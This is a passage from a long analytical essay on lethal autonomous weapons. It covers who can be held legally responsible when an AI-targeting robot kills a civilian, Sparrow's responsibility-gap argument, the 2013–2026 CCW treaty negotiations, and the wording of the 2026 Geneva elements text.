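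The other route is command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and a robot can't commit a crime because it can't have a guilty mind. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Gerald Mako, argues that the doctrine fails when applied to these weapons, but later argues that it can make commanders liable for deploying one with foreseeable, serious defects. The second position would be a good rule, but a court would have to extend the current doctrine to adopt it.

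What a commander should have known also depends on the oversight her army expects. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase specifies how many supervisors she should put on duty.

The **programmer** is harder to convict. He would have to intend the killing or knowingly help someone else commit a crime, and under the Rome Statute a helper must generally act for the purpose of making the crime easier. A programmer who secretly deleted the rule protecting civilians could meet that test, but one who trained the robot on too few pictures of people carrying farm tools could not. He may also have made the mistake years before someone dies, which makes its link to the death hard to see. Responsible Statecraft quotes the law professor Laurie Blank's term for this, "temporal accountability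 collapse". There may also be no single programmer responsible. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) stresses how many people and decisions lie behind each use of force.

The International Criminal Court can't try the **manufacturer**, because it has jurisdiction only over human beings. Civil law is more promising, since product liability often requires only a defect that caused the harm, not intent or knowledge. But American law gives military suppliers a strong defence. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), contractors are protected from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. The farmer's widow would have to overcome that defence while living in a village in a war zone. GIGA, a German research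 institute, notes that regulatory discussions have largely left out the liability of technology companies and their investors.

The **state** can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. This responsibility seems to hold even when a robot acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. Mako thinks such an attack is difficult to attribute to a state, but the army bought the robots, reviewed them and sent them to the road, and a state is still responsible for a shell that the wind blows off course.

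The widow's bigger problem is showing that the killing broke the law. The law of war generally excuses an honest and reasonable mistake about a target. If the army had tested the software at dusk and had good reason to trust it, the state may owe her nothing. If it had skipped those tests, it probably failed in its duty to take feasible precautions. To prove this, she would need classified test results and a court that could hear the case, but state immunity blocks most such claims. States sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal responsibility, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

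### Sparrow's argument

Cases like the farmer's are why some philosophers want to rule these weapons out altogether. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot fairly answer for learning machines whose behaviour they can't foresee. Society must then either do without the machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

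1. It is permissible to kill in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
5. No one else is left.
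6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also compared the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

His second premise describes a more independent machine than any now in use. The road unit's robots follow fixed rules, a threshold and a list of targets, and people can predict much of what they will do. The argument applies to them only partly, but more strongly as their software becomes more capable and harder to explain.

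### Answering for a weapon nobody can predict

The most common reply disputes the third premise. A commander may be unable to predict that a robot will shoot this farmer, but she can know that it sometimes shoots farmers, and she chose to send it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about civil negligence, which depends on whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. It concludes that an AI system's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, similarly denies that AI changes the moral structure of responsibility. It treats AI as the latest of many weapons, from artillery to guided missiles, that put distance between soldiers and the people they kill.

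Test results make this reply stronger. If trials show a true rate of 0.3 per cent and the commander expects 60,000 decisions a month, she knows that the robots will almost certainly carry out many unlawful attacks. A prosecutor could argue that these deaths follow "in the ordinary course of events", although a court might still find that she did not direct an attack against civilians. There is good reason to require the commander to sign the test results, because she should not be better off for refusing to read them.

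The reply works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose the true rate is one in 60,000, the army has tested for it honestly, and the farmer is that month's victim. Many people would call the commander's risk reasonable, and it is hard to say that she deserves punishment. But soldiers also kill people by reasonable mistake, and shells sometimes hit the wrong house. Nobody goes to prison for these deaths either, and few people conclude that artillery is impermissible. The gap in responsibility is therefore less unusual than Sparrow suggests. It would matter more if robots turned many deaths that now lead to prosecutions into blameless accidents. This is possible, since an army could prefer robots for that reason.

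The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime. This could help a victim's widow more than a trial would. It would also give governments a reason to buy safer robots, if the payments were large enough. It would not satisfy people who think an individual must be found guilty of a wrongful killing, and governments that resist lawsuits over their soldiers' mistakes are unlikely to agree to it.

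Logs would help with both kinds of claim. A good log of the farmer's death would record the picture, the λ of 0.97, the software version, the warning on the supervisor's screen and what she was doing during that minute. Arkin's responsibility advisor would add the name of whoever accepted responsibility for the mission. An investigator could then find out whether the commander had seen the results for dusk. Mako wants logging to be compulsory, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes recording who authorised each deployment and notifying the legislature within 72 hours.

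But a log that records the classifier's output of 0.97 may not show why it produced that number, and the army that keeps the log may have the most to lose from publishing it. The log might also show that everyone did their job even though the farmer died. *Physical AI* rightly notes that good records support accountability but don't determine who is legally liable.

### Assigning responsibility before anyone dies

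*Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes the lack of anyone to blame for a harm from what it calls an active responsibility gap, in which no one is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. Several recent proposals, like the accountability clauses in the Geneva drafts, try to close the active responsibility gap by assigning duties in advance.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, bases its rules on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Blycha and colleagues want a register that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, with software that checks each act against the system's legal limits and can revoke its authority. For military use, they discuss an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command.

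Chateigner's 2026 framework combines named roles, audits with undisclosed tests, and deployment tiers. In the road example, named roles would help if the engineers knew about the problem at dusk and the commander didn't. One named person would have to pass on the dusk results, and another would have to act on them. They might still fail to do so, but they couldn't claim it was someone else's job.

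The undisclosed tests are probably the most valuable part. A developer who knows the test villages can tune the software until it passes in all of them, and the 1,000 clean trials are then weak evidence of how it will perform in the next village. Hidden tests make this much harder, as long as the auditors replace them before the answers leak. The auditors also need to be independent of the army, which few armies would welcome. Under tiered permissions, the army could use the robots against tanks on a closed stretch of road while it gathers the evidence it would need before letting them near people, and could lose that permission after a failure.

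Chateigner also analyses eight cases from 1988 to 2025. This is a sensible start, because a framework that could not have helped in any known disaster would not be worth adopting. But it is much easier to see which officer should have had which duty after an accident than before it, and eight cases are too few to estimate how often the rules would have prevented a death. An army could learn more by applying the rules to a small unit for a year and publishing every failure, including those in which nobody died.

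## The international talks and why they have not produced a treaty

An army that builds something like the road unit can mostly choose whether to adopt named duties, hidden tests and accurate logs, but a treaty could require all three. Governments have discussed a treaty since 2013, mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW dates from 1980, has 128 parties, and restricts each kind of weapon through a separate protocol. None of its five protocols covers autonomous weapons. By November 2026, the parties had agreed on a description of how existing law applies to these weapons and on two more years of work, but not on negotiating a treaty.

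### Thirteen years of meetings

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to any party, according to SIPRI.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and states should review new weapons and guard against hacking and theft. Another principle is that people should not attribute human qualities to the machines. Nearly every government could accept the list because it added little to existing law. The principles did not limit where the road unit could fight or whom it could attack, or set a minimum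 number of supervisors.

Many states wanted more, and fourteen of them, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft treaty in 2023, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. A month later, the CCW's annual meeting gave the GGE the narrower task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". These elements could lead to a treaty, a voluntary code or nothing at all. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, Russia held up the rules of procedure at that meeting for more than a day, and states had to do much of their work informally, without observers in the room.

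Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the GGE for the next three years. He put possible compromises into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. Progress was slow at first. After the August 2024 session, Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome. A year later, Brazil read out the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (ICT4Peace, 2025) for 42 states, which called the rolling text "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the mandate and said they were ready to move towards negotiations on it. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to do so, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

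Delegates could spend much of a session arguing over single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long argument in September 2025 over whether the talks should cover all weapons that "select and engage" targets or only those that also "identify" them. The wording with "identify" prevailed. It covers fewer weapons, because a state could argue that a weapon falls outside it if a person identifies the target.

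The group also had little time, as it met formally for two weeks a year, or about 30 working days in three years. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and did little more than adopt a report and set dates.

In den Bosch opened the last session by reminding delegates of their mandate: "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026). On the final afternoon, 4 September 2026, he stopped the clock. The group resumed work at half past seven and adopted its report by consensus that night. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), found that American and Russian officials had removed several safeguards from the draft.

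One of the provisions dropped from the final text was a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants in a January consultation had complained that the draft omitted agreed language on predictability. According to the ICRC, the ban had wide support, but the final text mostly confirms general principles of the law of war.

### Votes in the General Assembly

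The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so the same governments look very different there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements, with a view to future negotiation |
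| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The vote totals have barely changed, although the requests have become more ambitious. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the 2025 request, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the vote of 29 October 2026. The change in who voted no is more important. In 2023 the United States voted in favour and India voted against. In 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, while China abstained.

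These votes do not show that 163 governments want a binding treaty, because the 2026 resolution asks for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. The resolutions themselves are also not binding. Løvold cites a count of about 130 countries that favour a treaty, and the campaign counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one at the November conference.

The Assembly held separate informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. These covered a wider subject than the Geneva talks, including the decision-support systems that those talks largely leave out, but they were not negotiations.

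### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the GGE's elements. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The seven countries did not specify any bans, but thought states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of repeating the discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version of the plan, ending in 2028.

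The United States proposed a voluntary document and a five-year mandate. The fullest comparison of the plans with the result is by Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site that worked from the adopted version of the final document:

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
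| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first morning of the conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traces the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers, including the European Union. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates negotiated informally.

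Løvold follows the wording through the last two days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan earlier in the week. After that, the text shrank:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody could really explain.
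- During Friday night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no commitment that it would bind anyone.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

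Russia reportedly objected to each of the terms deleted in that last round. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators announced the deal at half past four. It cites a Brazilian diplomat as saying that the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

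Under the new mandate, the GGE must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states can implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. It will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 and for ten more days in 2028, then report to that year's meeting of the parties.

Early reports differ on whether a binding treaty is still possible. Stanciuc, relying on Politico, writes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. But according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the GGE's report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Løvold also quotes the phrase "binding protocol". Politico is right that the decision doesn't commit states to a binding instrument, but it keeps the option open. States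 also did not decide whether the instrument will ban anything or what will happen if the GGE can't agree on a recommendation.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. This is true of the drafting, because the GGE will now write an instrument and not just a list of elements for one. But the new mandate, like the 2023 one, leaves open the instrument's legal nature, which is the question that divides states. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome because it would be "a meaningless waste of resources", but the states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate.

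### Why many states want new rules

Supporters of a treaty mostly agree on its outline. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed banning autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, banning those that target people, and regulating the rest. The ICRC's proposal is similar, except that its first ban covers unpredictable weapons.

The best argument for a treaty is that existing law is too general to settle the cases that matter. States already disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful, so two armies could buy the same robots, set very different thresholds and both claim to obey the law. A rule against targeting people would remove much of this disagreement. It would also be far easier to code than proportionality, because the software would not have to work out who is a civilian.

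Timing also matters, because it is much harder to get armies to give up a weapon once they have bought it, trained with it and come to depend on it. The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons dates from 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and it had 111 parties by May 2026. Armies could soon come to depend on drones that choose their own targets.

Blinding lasers were a minor weapon, however, and armies lost little by giving them up. A ban on targeting people would rule out most of the road unit's intended uses. It would also be hard to verify, since an army could comply during an inspection and install different software the next day. Supporters can answer that states have kept other rules of war without inspectors, and that wreckage can provide evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, though such evidence usually comes after people have died.

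### Why Russia and the United States say no

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. This position has some merit, since a weapon that can't tell fighters from civilians is already unlawful to use in a village, whatever its software, and an army that ignores the present law might ignore a new treaty too. But besides voting against a treaty, Russia tried to keep other governments from discussing one, and that is harder to justify by saying that the law is already clear.

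The United States made a more detailed case in a paper of 4 November. It argued that governments can easily revise a voluntary document as technology changes, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. A ban with a careless definition could outlaw a weapon that hits fewer bystanders than the one it replaces, such as a missile that turns away from a red cross.

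The argument about speed is weaker. Under Washington's own timetable, a first version would be ready at the end of 2029, two years after the seven states' draft protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers took less than three years to enter into force, so a protocol that states adopted in late 2027 could plausibly be law by 2030. A voluntary document is quicker only if governments write it quickly. It also places no legal obligation on an army under pressure, which is presumably part of its appeal. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before the conference.

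These two governments were the most visible opponents, but two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

### China, India and Türkiye

Some states accept parts of the regulation but want to control what it commits them to. China has said for years that it supports a ban in principle. Its 2022 proposal to the GGE classed a weapon as unacceptable only if it had all five listed features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on that definition would restrict China very little. The road unit would be exempt because it has a stop button. Still, a ban this narrow has the practical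 advantage that major powers might sign it.

India has argued that a binding treaty is premature and that the CCW is the right place for the talks because it includes the main military powers. It has also expressed concern about rules that stigmatise a technology or restrict access to it. This is understandable, since India has spent decades dealing with export controls that other countries wrote, but the concern is more relevant to trade in technology than to whether robots should be allowed to shoot people.

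According to the UN's automatic transcript, Türkiye said just before the GGE adopted its report that it would join the consensus, but with several conditions. It read the word "must" in the text as referring only to duties that each state already had, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It did not accept that the text required constant direct human control or required states to share source code or training data. It also did not want the group's work to serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

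This is a coherent position for a country that makes armed drones and wants to sell them. It also shows that a consensus text may settle little, because a state can agree to every sentence and still put on record an interpretation under which nothing changes.

### What consensus does to a text

The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. Consensus would be hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only 28 per cent of the time (0.99^128). In practice, the same few governments make most of the objections. In the First Committee, 97 per cent of those who voted yes or no in 2026 voted yes, but under the CCW's consensus rule the other 3 per cent could have blocked the same resolution.

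The consensus rule also affects the bargaining, because governments that want a treaty have to offer something to those that are content to go without one. So the concessions on the last night came almost entirely from the majority. The earlier protocols show that consensus need not prevent agreement, but the latest of them, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

A serious argument for keeping the rule is that a weak protocol that the main military powers follow could save more people than a strong one that they ignore. Japan's government told the UN in 2024 that states with advanced technology must take part if the rules are to be effective. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that if Russia, China and North Korea stay outside a protocol, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours.

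But a state doesn't need a veto to avoid being bound, because CCW protocols apply only to states that join them. Of the 128 parties, 17 had not joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to sign it. They probably didn't because treaties also affect states that stay out. A ban that a hundred countries accept makes a weapon harder to defend in public, harder to sell and harder to use alongside allies. Over time, it may also help to create customary law, which can bind states that never signed. Türkiye explicitly denied that the GGE's text reflected any such custom.

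### A treaty outside the CCW

States have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa 14 months later. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started a similar process, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. In both cases, the organisers chose states that already shared the aim, and no single government could block the result.

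The General Assembly offers another route to a treaty, and the Arms Trade Treaty is the closest precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A majority could in principle adopt a text on autonomous weapons the same way. Human Rights Watch recommended in 2022 that states look beyond the CCW, and Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about protecting people would now have to do so.

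The bans on mines and cluster munitions have a mixed record. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, which suggests that stigma can influence a government that never signed. But Russia has laid them across Ukraine, and Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty by February 2026. States apparently find it easier to give up a weapon when they do not expect to need it soon.

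Autonomous weapons would probably carry less stigma than landmines. A landmine is easy to recognise and goes on injuring farmers and children for years after a war. An autonomous drone looks much like a piloted one, and the difference may be a few lines of code. Cutting off supplies would also be difficult, because cheap computers like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone have many peaceful uses. Armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines.

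A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would still be worth more than its critics think. It could ban weapons that target people, which the CCW is unlikely to do while Russia and the United States object, and it would bind the countries that joined. At least at first, these would mostly be the countries least likely to build a road unit. But many countries buy weapons instead of developing them, and a manufacturer that wanted to sell to treaty members would have a reason to offer a version that complied.

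Supporters could prepare an alternative while staying in the CCW. They could take part in the GGE's 2027 sessions and also agree among themselves on a date for moving the text elsewhere if Russia and the United States still refuse to negotiate. On the last night in Geneva, they had no such plan and conceded almost everything to avoid leaving with nothing. With an alternative ready, they could turn down a weak text, and the states blocking a protocol would have to consider that their veto might lead to a stricter treaty written without them.

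## What the 2026 Geneva text would require of such a force

A stricter treaty does not exist yet, so the closest thing to agreed international rules for the road unit is the set of elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. The elements bind nobody, but the instrument that the group must now write will very probably build on them. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four drafts that came before the final report, dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, was fuller than the adopted text, and the main differences show what the group gave up to reach agreement:

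| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weapon | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Loss of life | Not in the main definition | In the main definition |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | Restriction gone by July |
| Making or selling weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph deleted on 3 September |
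| The weapon's effects | States ensure that they "are understood" | States ensure that they can be understood |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### The definition

Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". To count as one, the system must be able to identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and its attacks must be able to cause "loss of life".

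The road unit fits this description despite its six supervisors. Its robots fire unless someone objects, so they are capable of completing an attack without anyone intervening. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter.

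On that reading, the definition might still cover the unit even if its robots need a supervisor's approval to attack. If only a software setting makes them wait for approval, they remain capable of attacking without it. A robot whose gun physically cannot fire without a signal from the command post would fall outside the definition. This distinction is sensible because an army losing a battle could change a setting in minutes. But it also means the definition covers remotely controlled weapons with an autonomous mode that their owners may never use.

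In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but thinks the definition leaves important questions open, including which equipment counts as part of the weapon. He took "functionally integrated" to cover only components that the weapon needs to work. This would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that "operating together" means the same thing in less disputed words. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one machine may spot a target, another check it and a third fire, and they may swap roles in the next attack.

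If each robot on the road can also use five outside sources, such as an aerial drone or the intelligence database at headquarters, and each source may be connected or not, a single robot has 32 possible combinations (2^5). The word "capable" widens the scope further, since a database may count as a component merely because it could contribute to an attack. Sari points out that such equipment might then need its own legal review, and he is not sure that states intended this. The wide reading is probably safer for the villagers, because if the database wrongly lists a family's truck as an enemy vehicle, the robots may shoot at it however good their own software is.

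Delegations also disagreed about the reference to loss of life. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of the talks, shows South Korea proposing on 31 August to add lethal force to the main definition. Panama objected that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage, and has no special category of lethal weapons. New Zealand warned that any such wording would have to refer to what a weapon can do rather than the result of each use.

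The adopted definition largely follows New Zealand's advice. It covers the road robots even when they hit only empty trucks, because their machine guns can kill. It should also cover the Phalanx, which normally shoots at missiles, because its shells could kill a pilot. It would not cover a drone that can only catch other drones in a net, or a laser that could blind people but not kill them, although another CCW protocol already bans laser weapons designed to blind people.

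### Targets that people have already chosen

The definition has an exception for a "specific group of targets". States wanted this exception for weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles. In den Bosch explained that it applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the group, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. It does not apply when they give the system a category and leave it to determine which objects belong.

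An attack may fall under the exception if the commander of the road unit picks out four tanks parked at a bend and sends robots to destroy them, but not if she orders the robots to attack any tank on the road. The 6 a.m. order to attack trucks that carry fighters also applies to a category of targets, so the unit stays within the definition.

Ireland thought the exception was a loophole, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If the robots take six hours to reach the bend, one tank's crew may have surrendered by then, and a farmer may have parked a tractor beside the others. Brazil suggested tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and several other delegations, including the ICRC's, preferred the wording "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had chosen each target, not just the group.

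The group kept the chair's word order. His explanation removes some of the danger but not the problem of delay, and it is only a statement on the record. An army that wanted to avoid the rules could call a whole enemy brigade a "specific group", and other governments would have to argue from the transcript that the army was wrong.

### Banned weapons and banned uses

The December draft prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. The road unit would pass this test easily, because its guns are ordinary and it could lawfully attack tanks on a stretch of road that the army has closed to villagers. A robot with a very inaccurate classifier might also pass, since there is usually somewhere without civilians, such as an empty desert, where it could be used lawfully.

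Paragraph 32 of the July draft is harder to satisfy. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The rule depends on the circumstances of each use, so it would not ban any weapon outright. On the last afternoon, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions worded as "must", so some version of the rule may have survived. Either way, parties to Additional Protocol I have a similar duty, because the Protocol already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as it requires.

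The unit should meet this requirement on the closed stretch if the army has tested it properly, but it would very likely fail among the villagers. A classifier that is right about 99 people in 100 would still flag as many civilians as fighters there. The commander could predict that result quite accurately, but she could not confine the harm to the fighters.

Singapore argued, according to United Nations transcripts, that the law judges an attack by what the attacker expects and does not require perfect prediction. This is right, because requiring perfect prediction would make most artillery unlawful. But an attacker who expects half the targets to be civilians has a reason not to attack.

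An ethics code would help with this rule more than with most others, because the governor's ceilings and prohibitions limit a weapon's effects, at least when its map and classifier are right.

The group also deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with exceptions for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcripts, In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He feared that "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers of autonomous weapons and the risk of diversion.

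Without that paragraph, the text would deal mainly with use. A manufacturer could sell thousands of robots that no buyer could lawfully send into a village, and the seller's government would not be ignoring any specific provision on transfers. The buyer would have to find the problem in its own legal review, if it did one.

### Where the word "human" went

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" means that "human" no longer describes "control". Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could suggest that people must continuously control a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control is only one of the kinds of control an army needs. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had objected to the earlier wording in 2025, calling it new, denying that IHL required it, and pointing out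 that states did not agree on its meaning.

Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked states to link "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the draft still made clear that humans exercise control. Another part of the draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become a formality.

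The change helps an army that wants to build the road unit. The army can say that the ethics code is the control and that the commander's decision at six in the morning is the human judgment. Under the December wording, opponents could more easily have objected that software is not human control.

The ICRC does not insist on direct control over the weapon either. It told the group that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander might therefore need no veto if she restricts the mission tightly enough to foresee what the robots will do. She could have that foresight for a few hours on the closed stretch. On the open road, six supervisors with 36 seconds for each decision would not give it to her, so the unit would probably fail the ICRC's test there despite having more human supervision.

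Singapore opposed a stronger amendment that would have required people to be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It said this was impossible for air defences that have only seconds to respond. That objection is fair for a gun like the Phalanx but less persuasive for the road unit, which could wait a few minutes before shooting at a pickup truck. A rule with an exception for incoming missiles and drones would have met Singapore's concern and still stopped the robots from firing while the enemy jams their link.

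### The human legal assessment

The December draft required "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Human Rights Watch described the July version as requiring oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess compliance with the law and ethical considerations. In den Bosch told states at a preparatory meeting after the adoption that the final text specifies how people exercise control and judgment, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not describe the legal assessment.

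An ethics code cannot carry out this assessment, however well it works. The December draft also stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". When the governor detects no applicable prohibition, it has compared stored records with sensor data, but no person has yet decided whether killing the sniper justifies the danger to the family in the house.

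The governor's casualty estimate and the responsibility advisor can make the supervisor's work easier. But a supervisor who approves every strike the governor permits is authorizing strikes without assessing them.

The draft did not specify when the assessment must take place. It referred to the effects of the weapon's *functions*, which a commander could arguably assess once for a whole mission. Bangladesh wanted people to base the assessment on the anticipated effects and circumstances of the attack, which would require much more than general approval. Under that stricter standard, a person would have to make a new assessment before the force attacked the pickup truck that arrives at noon, unless the commander had already ruled out such attacks.

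The stricter view fits proportionality better, because nobody at six in the morning can weigh the danger to passengers on a bus that has not left its depot. The army could satisfy this view by limiting autonomous attacks to tanks with nobody else nearby and requiring a supervisor's approval for every other attack, but then much of the killing would no longer be autonomous.

### Limits on an operation

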